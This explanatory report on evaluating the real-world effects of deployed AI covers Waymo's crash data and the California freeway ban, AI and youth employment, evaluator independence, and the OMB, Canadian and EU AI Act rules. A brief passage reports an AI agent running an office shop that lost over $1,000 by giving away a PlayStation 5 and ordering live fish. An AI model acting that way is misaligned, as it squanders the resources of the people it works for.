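The average hides differences between types of crash. Compared with human drivers, the taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, even after more than 270 million miles.

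### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

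Waymo said that the incidents at the closure had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then stopped all US freeway rides, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The crash rates did not cover this failure. Waymo had left freeways out of its comparison because its cars had driven relatively few miles on them. A freeway injury rate would not have revealed the problem either, since nobody was hurt at the closure. Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it is not evidence about whether the cars recognise a closed lane at freeway speed.

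Incident reports revealed the failure and showed that it had happened before. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and that the company had already taken corrective action. The repeat in November is strong evidence that the correction was inadequate. But the reports do not give a failure rate. To calculate one and compare it with that of human drivers, somebody would need to know how many closures the cars had passed correctly and how often human drivers enter them by mistake. Waymo could probably get the first number from its driving logs.

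The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for such a small sample, but an exact calculation shows that three entries without an injury are compatible with an injury risk of up to 63% per entry. The calculation treats the entries as independent, which is a favorable assumption because all three cars entered the same closure. Waiting for enough injuries to calculate a precise rate would have left workers on foot at risk.

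The DMV was right to issue its order without experimental evidence, because the incident reports showed a clear and repeated failure and the order applied only to the roads where the failure had happened.

### Experiments on live products

A company can run an experiment on a live product by giving a new feature to a random share of its users. This is much cheaper than recruiting people for a trial, and it can include millions of people who behave as they normally would.

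The main bias comes from the choice of outcome. A company can easily see whether people send more messages or come back the next day, but not whether they sleep worse or learn less. A feature that made people dependent on a chatbot could therefore look like a success. As in field tests, people in the two groups can affect each other. Many people would also object if they learned that a company had randomly given them a version it suspected was worse for their health.

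When researchers cannot run an experiment, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people more than others. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an example. Economists compare jobs that are more exposed to AI, usually meaning that AI could do more of the tasks, with jobs that are less exposed. Suppose that employment of young people falls by 10% in the more exposed jobs and by 6% in the others. The difference of four percentage points is an estimate of AI's effect, assuming that employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

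That assumption is the weak point. If technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, employment in programming, an exposed job, would have fallen even without AI. A job can also be exposed without AI being used in it, because the employer may not have adopted any AI tools.

### Is AI costing young people jobs?

Three studies from 2026 appear to disagree about AI's effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially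 cut hiring, according to a report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The difference arises partly because hiring changes faster than headcount. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses ten a year and hires ten replacements. If it hires only eight, its hiring falls by 20% but its headcount falls by 2%. The French findings on hiring and headcount are therefore compatible, and the people who lose out are mostly those looking for a first job.

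An employment gap between two groups can also appear without any loss of jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten of them move from the first group to the second. Exposed jobs now employ 90 young people, 18% fewer than the 110 in other jobs, although nobody is out of work. The American gap of 19% could reflect lost jobs, movement between jobs or both. The study can therefore report a large gap for young workers and no widespread displacement.

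The Canadian result shows why researchers need to compare exposed jobs with jobs that AI barely affects. When hiring falls in the barely affected jobs, something other than AI must be reducing it, such as a weak economy. That cause probably affects exposed jobs too, so a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs would attribute too much of the fall to AI. AI could still have an additional effect, which would show up as a larger fall in the exposed jobs.

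There may also be real differences between the countries. Employers may have adopted AI at different speeds, and a French firm that is unsure about the future may be especially reluctant to offer a permanent contract. So the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. None found a broad loss of jobs. They provide reasonable evidence that some young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, at least in the United States and France, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

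### Does the evidence apply to the next version?

Evidence after release takes months or years to collect, and the model may change in the meantime, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI ran automated tests on a set of difficult mental-health conversations, which rated 27% of replies from an earlier version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's guidelines, compared with 92% from the updated version in October 2025. A study of how GPT-5 responded to people in crisis in September 2025 could have been badly out of date a month later.

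The measurements can also change. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps revising its definitions and methods. If the share of users with signs of psychosis rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, the cause could be the model, the users or a more sensitive detector. A developer can measure the detector's effect by running the new detector on a sample of old conversations, if it still has them and may lawfully use them.

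A cumulative record can hide a change for the worse. Waymo combines results from all its software releases, and in June Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes over about 220 million miles. If the crash rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles between releases would make each estimate less certain, but a regulator deciding about the latest release should still ask for its results separately.

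Hospitals may fail to evaluate a new version because, as Kellogg and colleagues point out, a vendor can change a model without its customers knowing. They also argue that a flaw in one model should lead to checks of related models, since many learn from similar data by similar methods. Evaluators should be slower to assume that a new version shares its predecessor's strengths than that it shares its flaws, because wrongly assuming a strength may hurt people, while checking for an old flaw usually takes little work.

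A new setting can change an AI system's effects as much as a new version can. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. Claude lost money in the first trial. With improved models and a second AI agent to supervise, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its good results with Anthropic's staff were poor evidence of how it would handle different customers.

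Some evidence stays useful for longer because it concerns people rather than the model. The share of patients who stay at home after a chatbot wrongly reassures them may change little when the developer updates the model, though it could rise as people come to trust chatbots more. How often the model gives false reassurance can change with each update, so the developer has to measure it again. An evaluator who has recorded the two rates separately needs to replace only the second.

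A long record can also be evidence of how well a developer decides what to release. Waymo assesses each new version before release, and uses its crash data partly to check whether those assessments work. If many successive versions have been safe, that is a reason to expect the next one to be safe, as long as the company keeps using the same process for the same kind of driving. Driving on city streets, for example, did little to test that process for freeway construction zones.

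The most direct way to compare two versions is to run both at once. A developer could keep a randomly chosen 5% of users on the old model for a few weeks and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. For a service with 800 million weekly users, that would be 40 million people, enough to detect differences in quite rare outcomes if the developer measured more than clicks. The developer should not do this when the old version has a known and serious flaw, because it would be withholding a safer product from those users only to make the comparison possible.

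## Who would run the evaluations?

No organisation is well placed to evaluate a popular AI system's effects by itself. Developers have records of how people use the system, while the hospitals, schools and employers that deploy it have records of what happened to those people afterwards. Developers and deployers both have reasons to hope for a good result. Outside researchers may have no such stake, but they usually lack the data. The best arrangement is probably for an independent team to analyse records from both groups, with the developer neither choosing that team nor paying it directly, though very little evaluation works this way at present.

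### Nobody sees the whole chain

Suppose a pupil uses a mathematics tutor that a company has built on another firm's model. The model's developer may see the text of the messages, but probably not who wrote them. The tutoring company knows which pupil wrote them, but not the pupil's final exam mark. The school knows the mark, but not whether the pupil asked the tutor for hints or copied its answers. Each could report honestly on the data it has and still miss the tutor's effect on learning.

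*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell models to other businesses, lack information from deployers about how much people use the models and for what purposes.

A tutoring company's records can often be linked to a school's. The company and the school could replace pupils' names with codes, using the same code for the same pupil, and send the records to a trusted third party, which would match them and pass them to researchers. The school should include pupils who never used the tutor, as a comparison group. Linking the records requires permission or a legal basis, and schools must measure learning in the same way.

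Ho and colleagues suspect that many US government agencies already have enough legal authority to evaluate AI, and that the real obstacle is a lack of infrastructure such as linked records and standard definitions of outcomes. A federal commission proposed a National Secure Data Service to link records across agencies, but Congress left it out of the law that followed in 2018.

### Comparing the candidates

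The table gives rough judgements about typical organisations, and there are exceptions to most of them.

| Candidate | Data it already has | Skill | Independence | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usage records, rarely outcomes | Strong at experiments on its own product | Weak | Ample at large firms |
| Deployer, such as a hospital or school | Outcomes, sometimes usage | Varies a lot | Mixed, since it chose the product | Usually tight |
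| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the client shares | Strong at testing models, less often at measuring outcomes | Depends on who chooses and pays | Fees |
| Government institute | Whatever a law or agreement provides | Strong, but with few staff | Good towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Public budget, which can change with the government |
| University | Little without a partner | Strong at trials | Fairly good, unless it relies on a company for money or data | Grants |
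| Statistical agency | Employment and earnings, rarely AI use | Strong at surveys and linking records | Good | Public budget |

Large developers clearly know how to run experiments. Ho and colleagues point out that technology companies rarely change even the colour of a button without a randomised test, yet often release high-stakes AI based on internal benchmarks, anecdotes and demonstrations. Developers can also act on results faster than anyone else, so it makes sense for them to do much of the routine monitoring, but relying on them for the final judgement is a problem.

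Deployers care more directly about whether a product works, but they don't always check. Lawyers at one leading US law firm tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive. A hospital that has spent heavily on a system may also be reluctant to find out that it doesn't help.

Universities and deployers can make up for each other's weaknesses. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial that Stanford researchers ran with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor. Staff who reviewed benefit claims used an AI tool to help establish the facts. They liked it, and results were better than in the past. But comparison with a control group did not show the time savings the researchers had expected, though it did suggest that different reviewers might handle claims more consistently. Ho and Martin both worked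 on the trial, so they are not neutral about its merits. Still, it is a good example of why user satisfaction is not enough, since a department that had only surveyed its staff would probably have bought the tool to save time.

Statistical agencies are the best source of evidence on effects across the economy. The studies of young workers' jobs had to estimate AI's effects by comparing occupations, because employment records do not show who uses AI. An agency could add questions about AI use to its regular surveys. This would be cheap compared with a new trial, but AI use would not be randomly assigned.

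### What developers report now

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at model release with 248 later sources, including peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came only from outsiders, 17 only from developers and 20 from both.

The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each topic from 0 to 3. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. For environmental impact and financial costs, they adapted the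 scale to cover facts such as the hardware used.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap appeared for all seven topics. Among 16 selected developers, Google had the highest average, at 1.30. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers or moderators.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each topic, so a study that ignored privacy would not have lowered the outside average for privacy, while a developer's release report that ignored it got a zero. The low scores still show how little a reader can learn from the documents that come with a model.

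Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so difficulty alone cannot explain the lack of reporting. Meta reported bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the decline in reporting.

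Outside researchers cannot run every evaluation. With ordinary access to a chatbot, they can test it for bias, but they cannot find out how much its developer paid the people who labelled its training data.

Even the outside evaluations in this study are mostly not consequential evaluations. The researchers looked at properties of the model itself and deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. They also scored how much detail a report gave, not whether its methods were sound. The developer of an AI tutor could therefore score 3 on every topic without anyone knowing whether pupils learn from the tutor.

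### What developers disclose about use and impact

Wan and colleagues scored 13 large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. They had also added companies, including two from China. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies had stopped disclosing certain information.

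| Area | Average share of indicators met | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Impact | 29% | Which products and customers use it, and any assessment of its benefits |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 43% | How outsiders can report flaws, and what the company discloses about incidents |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | What users may and may not do, and how the company enforces this |

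Companies were much more open about their rules for users than about what users did. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

The indicators also measure less than their headings suggest. Six of the seven impact indicators concern who uses a model and in which products. The seventh covers whether the company has disclosed an assessment of the model's benefits, and none covers whether users came to harm. The researchers also award the point to a company that admits it lacks the information and names who has it. This sensibly rewards honesty, but it means a company can score highly even if nobody has measured the model's effects.

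### Independence and money

Ho and colleagues argue that the central problems are giving evaluators enough resources and making them independent of the people who build and operate AI systems. Their first example is a start-up that offered its AI platform to a prominent American law school under a licence that prohibited the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, but Ho and colleagues suspect it may have been a standard clause. If so, less careful customers have probably signed it. A secondary school with such a contract would breach it by comparing pupils' marks with and without the product.

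Evaluators need both independence and enough staff, and having only one achieves little. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time evaluation staff, because requests to fund a central team failed. Even if those few people are independent, they can't run trials of every important AI system.

The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, had the means to track a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. It reported beating its target on every measure, including the system's uptime and the value of the drugs it helped to seize. None of the measures covered how often the system was wrong. An independent evaluator would have been much more likely to ask how many innocent travellers the system had flagged.

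Ho and colleagues propose several institutions, including a non-profit modelled on MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and US federal agencies helped to create in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. The new non-profit would test AI systems in real settings and develop standards for doing so. Foundations could also set up a temporary fund to pay for trials and for the long follow-up that ordinary budgets rarely cover.

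Within government, proponents favour a small central team that helps many agencies. The US had one, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards, often with academics on temporary assignment. It no longer exists under the second Trump administration. Its history is good evidence that a small team can do a lot of work and that a new government can abolish it.

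They also want governments to make bans on testing unenforceable in public contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety. This would cost very little and would let customers run trials they might otherwise be forbidden to run, but it would not give them the skill or money to do so. Private customers would still have to refuse such bans themselves, which is easier for a prominent law school than for a small clinic.

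Some developers will object that requiring these evaluations slows innovation. Ho and colleagues accept that evaluation can become paperwork for its own sake, but think it can also help good products sell by giving buyers better evidence about which ones work. That seems most plausible for systems that hospitals or schools buy after comparing several products, and less plausible for a free chatbot whose users never read an evaluation.

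### The US government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main contact with developers on testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards competitiveness and national security. According to NIST's description, quoted by Ho and colleagues, the centre prioritises "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and assessing AI systems from adversary countries.

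These questions are mostly about capabilities rather than consequences. Agreements that give government testers access to models help answer them, particularly before release. The agreements would help much less with consequential evaluation unless they also covered usage records and involved the organisations that hold data on outcomes.

CAISI has shown some interest in how AI systems perform in real use. In December 2025, its Applied Systems team advertised for a scientist to evaluate complete AI systems in workplaces and other settings. But Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST was continuing the ARIA programme, whose pilot had testers plan meals and trips with AI. NIST had also had mass layoffs, and two of the eight people who wrote the pilot's report had left by the time it came out.

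A national institute could be the right body to coordinate consequential evaluations, since it can work with several competing developers at once. It would need a mandate that covers ordinary harms, such as missed diagnoses, as well as weapons. A mandate set in law would be harder to reverse than one that depends on a minister.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Governments increasingly want outsiders to check AI systems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside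 staff working within AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. Many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press). *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adds that the companies either produce the evidence for their own safety claims or choose the outside firm that does.

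The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while negotiating a much better-paid job at the company whose product they are assessing. These gaps do not show that any evaluator has softened a report, but they are fairly easy to close, for example by requiring disclosure of donors' investments and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company they have assessed.

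Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to deal with. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and disclosing that risk does not remove the pressure. A university team that needs a company's data for its next paper faces the same pressure.

The best remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Suppose ten evaluators are qualified and two are lenient. If developers choose, the lenient two could end up with most of the work, which would give the other eight a reason to become lenient too. If a regulator assigns evaluators at random, each gets about a tenth of the work however strict it is. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with pollution auditors in India as evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully.

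Developers can pay fees into a common pool, so that an evaluator's income does not depend on pleasing one client. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Each developer's share need not be large. If five developers split the cost of two trials a year like the one with laboratory novices, at $1.9 million per trial, each would pay $760,000. Pooling fees would also be safer than relying entirely on foundations, whose donors may have made their money in AI.

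There is less agreement on when to involve an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large developers, says its members use outside assessors where they think it appropriate, with timing and depth that suit the model and the risk. The European think tank interface proposed that EU rules require outside assessment unless the developer can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The developers are right that some models need much more scrutiny than others, but that is a reason for a regulator to vary the requirement, not to let developers decide. Under interface's proposal, a developer that didn't want an assessment could get an exemption by searching half-heartedly. A regulator could conduct the search instead.

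California's legislators have considered two approaches. According to the California State Senate's *Too many AI cooks in the kitchen?*, SB 813 would let the attorney general's office appoint an expert panel to assess high-risk models, but the assessments would be voluntary. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state but would not dictate how they carry out their checks. It would also ban conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), which listed the bill as not yet enacted in March 2026. Enrolment would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not change who hires the others.

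### Access that produces evidence

Outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Some researchers also risk punishment for testing a product without permission. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. They want a legal safe harbour to protect researchers who test systems in good faith. This would help people who look for faults that a company does not want to publicise, but it would not give them data on outcomes.

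Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Who could run a consequential evaluation depends on what evaluators may do with their access to a company. An evaluator who spends two weeks inside the company can check whether its monitoring exists and whether staff respond to alarms. To find out whether a chatbot harms people, the evaluator would need to choose which outcome to measure, obtain a comparison group, follow people for months, and publish the result even if the company dislikes it. If the access agreement leaves out any of these, the evaluation may produce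 a reassuring report with little evidence behind it.

Companies have some good reasons to limit access, including protecting trade secrets and their users' privacy. For tests of a model's internal workings, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system that would run on secure hardware and show evaluators the signals they need without revealing the model's raw parameters. A similar approach could work for usage records. Researchers would send their analysis to a secure computer that holds the records and get back only totals that identify nobody. The developer would have to let someone check that the records were complete, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell whether it had removed any conversations.

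Publishing the methods is another safeguard, and it needs no special technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and which version of a system they examined. Someone who reads that an AI tutor for children "passed an independent evaluation" could then learn that the evaluator tested last year's version on adults. Registering the study plan in advance would also make it harder to leave out an outcome that turned out badly.

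### Finding enough skilled people

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that organizations that deploy AI want independent assurance, meaning outside checking and certification of AI systems, but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes a growing global industry worth several billion pounds, so there is already demand for evaluators. But someone good at finding security flaws in a model may have no experience of running a trial in a hospital. If governments required evaluations faster than people could learn to do them, companies would probably get a lot of certificates that provided little evidence of their systems' real-world effects.

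Accreditation could help customers identify competent evaluators if it covers the right skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who audits the auditors, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit if such assurance were required. Assurance firms should not write the standards alone. One Californian proposal, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would give that task to a commission that includes representatives of civil society and workers.

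Accreditation cannot create expertise, so a new requirement should probably start with a few widely used products in areas such as health and education, where researchers already know how to run trials. Regulators could bring in some of these researchers quickly on temporary assignments. A central team could publish a standard evaluation design for each kind of product. A school district could then follow the design for AI tutors, contribute its exam results, and leave the analysis to statisticians who also serve fifty other districts.

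## What do existing laws require?

None of the AI laws and government rules described below would require anyone to find out whether a popular chatbot leaves its users better or worse off. The closest requirements apply to governments' own use of AI. US federal agencies, for example, must compare certain systems with the process they would replace. Laws on the most powerful general-purpose models focus on rare catastrophes, and mostly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report very serious incidents.

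We can compare these rules by asking whether they require evidence of effects or only paperwork and evidence of capabilities, whether the evidence comes before or after release, who has to produce it, and what an authority may do with it.

### US agencies and their own AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in its April 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies base decisions on it in diagnosing patients, deciding benefit claims or identifying criminal suspects. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

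An agency that wants to use AI to help decide disability claims, for example, must first test the system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and complete an impact assessment. The assessment sets out the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the possible effects of using or not using AI, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse impacts and, when appropriate, let people appeal to a human.

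Few AI rules require a counterfactual like this comparison with the existing process. For example, if staff currently take 40 days to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 8% of eligible people, an agency might predict that AI will reduce these figures to 25 days and 6%. Others could later check that forecast. But OMB accepts either "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so the agency could instead explain in a paragraph why the tool should save time. The agency also chooses which benefits to assess, so it might count faster decisions but not wrongful refusals.

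The duties after deployment are weaker. Agencies have to monitor for harm and unforeseen circumstances, but they don't have to check whether the promised benefits arrived. A federal agency could comply with M-25-21 without using a control group like the one in the Colorado trial of a tool for benefit claims.

Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, when possible, people can opt out. This is sensible, because an agency may need a pilot to produce the evidence for its assessment. However, the exemption doesn't require agencies to measure anything during the pilot. The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements for a system, for example if meeting them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them, but they don't have to publish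 the impact assessments.

If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This is a strict requirement, but agencies largely enforce it on themselves. The practices do not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies, and the memo gives the public no right to enforce it.

### What agencies can demand from sellers

The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchases. According to the OECD, it applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. These contracts must let the agency regularly evaluate a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter or twice a year. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. These data should resemble what the system handles in real use,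 and the seller should not have access to them.

A seller can't train its model on the test questions or use its contract to forbid testing. It must give agencies the access and time to complete their evaluations, though an agency may let the seller run the tests under close supervision.

The protection is limited because contracts only have to let agencies disclose test results internally. If one department found that a product made its decisions worse, other departments might learn about it, but a state government or private hospital considering the same product might not.

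Agencies could also meet the testing requirement with a capability benchmark. For example, an agency could run the claims tool on 1,000 old files and count its mistakes. That would be a good test of the tool's outputs, but it would not show whether staff catch the mistakes or whether applicants give up when the tool asks for more documents.

OMB recommends several useful practices but does not require them. It encourages agencies to make sellers meet a performance standard before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also recommends checking periodically whether a system is worth its cost, and setting criteria in advance for when to stop using it. An agency that adopted all of these practices and added a comparison group would have most of a consequential evaluation.

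### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the M-25-21 practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on a survey of 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most substantial response among those described, filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the deadline seems to have taken some systems out of use.

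Other agencies complied less fully. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed both the monitoring plans and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about how people could appeal decisions in its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database.

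Some agencies reclassified their systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since office assistant software often isn't used to make important decisions. But an agency that classifies its own systems has an incentive to choose the category that requires less work.

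The inventories also show that an agency can comply with a reporting requirement without providing evidence of a tool's effects. The completed monitoring field records only that the Department of Veterans Affairs says it monitors the colonoscopy tool. A patient would also want to know whether doctors who use the tool find more cancers, and how many people have unnecessary procedures because of it.

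### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has had similar rules for longer. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or help make administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that covers topics such as the decision, the data and the people affected. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more expert review and a human making the final decision.

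The questionnaire is quick and gives every department the same starting point. Departments must also publish the results. But the score reflects what officials expect and which precautions they say they have taken. Two departments could give identical answers about two immigration tools even if one tool made twice as many mistakes as the other.

Other parts of the directive come closer to a consequential evaluation. Departments must monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule and publish information on how effectively and efficiently the systems meet the programme's aims. Duties to report on benefits after deployment are rare, and this one would be much stronger if departments also had to state what the programme would have achieved without the system.

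Canada's rules and the OMB memos cover only what the government does, so a school or a private clinic can use the same product without following them.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either AI parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in hiring, education and access to essential services. The Act calls a developer that puts a system on the market a "provider".

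Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them just before they were due to start on 2 August. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same dates.

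#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 places the duty on deployers before they first use a system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the wording from before the July amendment.

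Take a city that wants to use AI to assess applications for housing support. It has to describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the city will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

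The city then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in its country. The city must update any information it considers out of date.

This is an assessment of consequences that starts from the people affected rather than from the model, but it is only a forecast. The city doesn't have to run a pilot, estimate how often a harm will happen, or compare the system with the staff who currently assess applications. It can also rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out, which saves effort but may miss whatever is unusual about the city's own applicants. Article 27 requires the city to notify the authority, but not to wait for its approval.

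The Commission's AI Office must produce a template for these assessments. It could make them more useful by asking what evidence supports each risk and how often the harm already happens. Both questions would fit under the duty to describe specific risks, though the AI Office probably couldn't use a template to require a trial.

#### Monitoring and incident reports

After a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. This gives the provider a reason to ask its customers for information it can't collect itself.

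However, the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and security. The provider of a tool that marks pupils' work could therefore comply with Article 72 by monitoring the tool's error rate, without finding out whether pupils at schools with the tool learn more than pupils at other schools.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread harms. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident is enough to require a report.

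This low threshold for causation helps only when there is an incident to notice. If a hiring tool reduces older applicants' chances by a tenth, no single rejection will look like an incident, and only a comparison of hiring rates across age groups would reveal the problem.

Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so they will probably take practical effect only on the postponed dates. Authorities will then be able to require a company to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If somebody collects good evidence of actual harm, authorities could therefore act on it even when the company's paperwork is in order.

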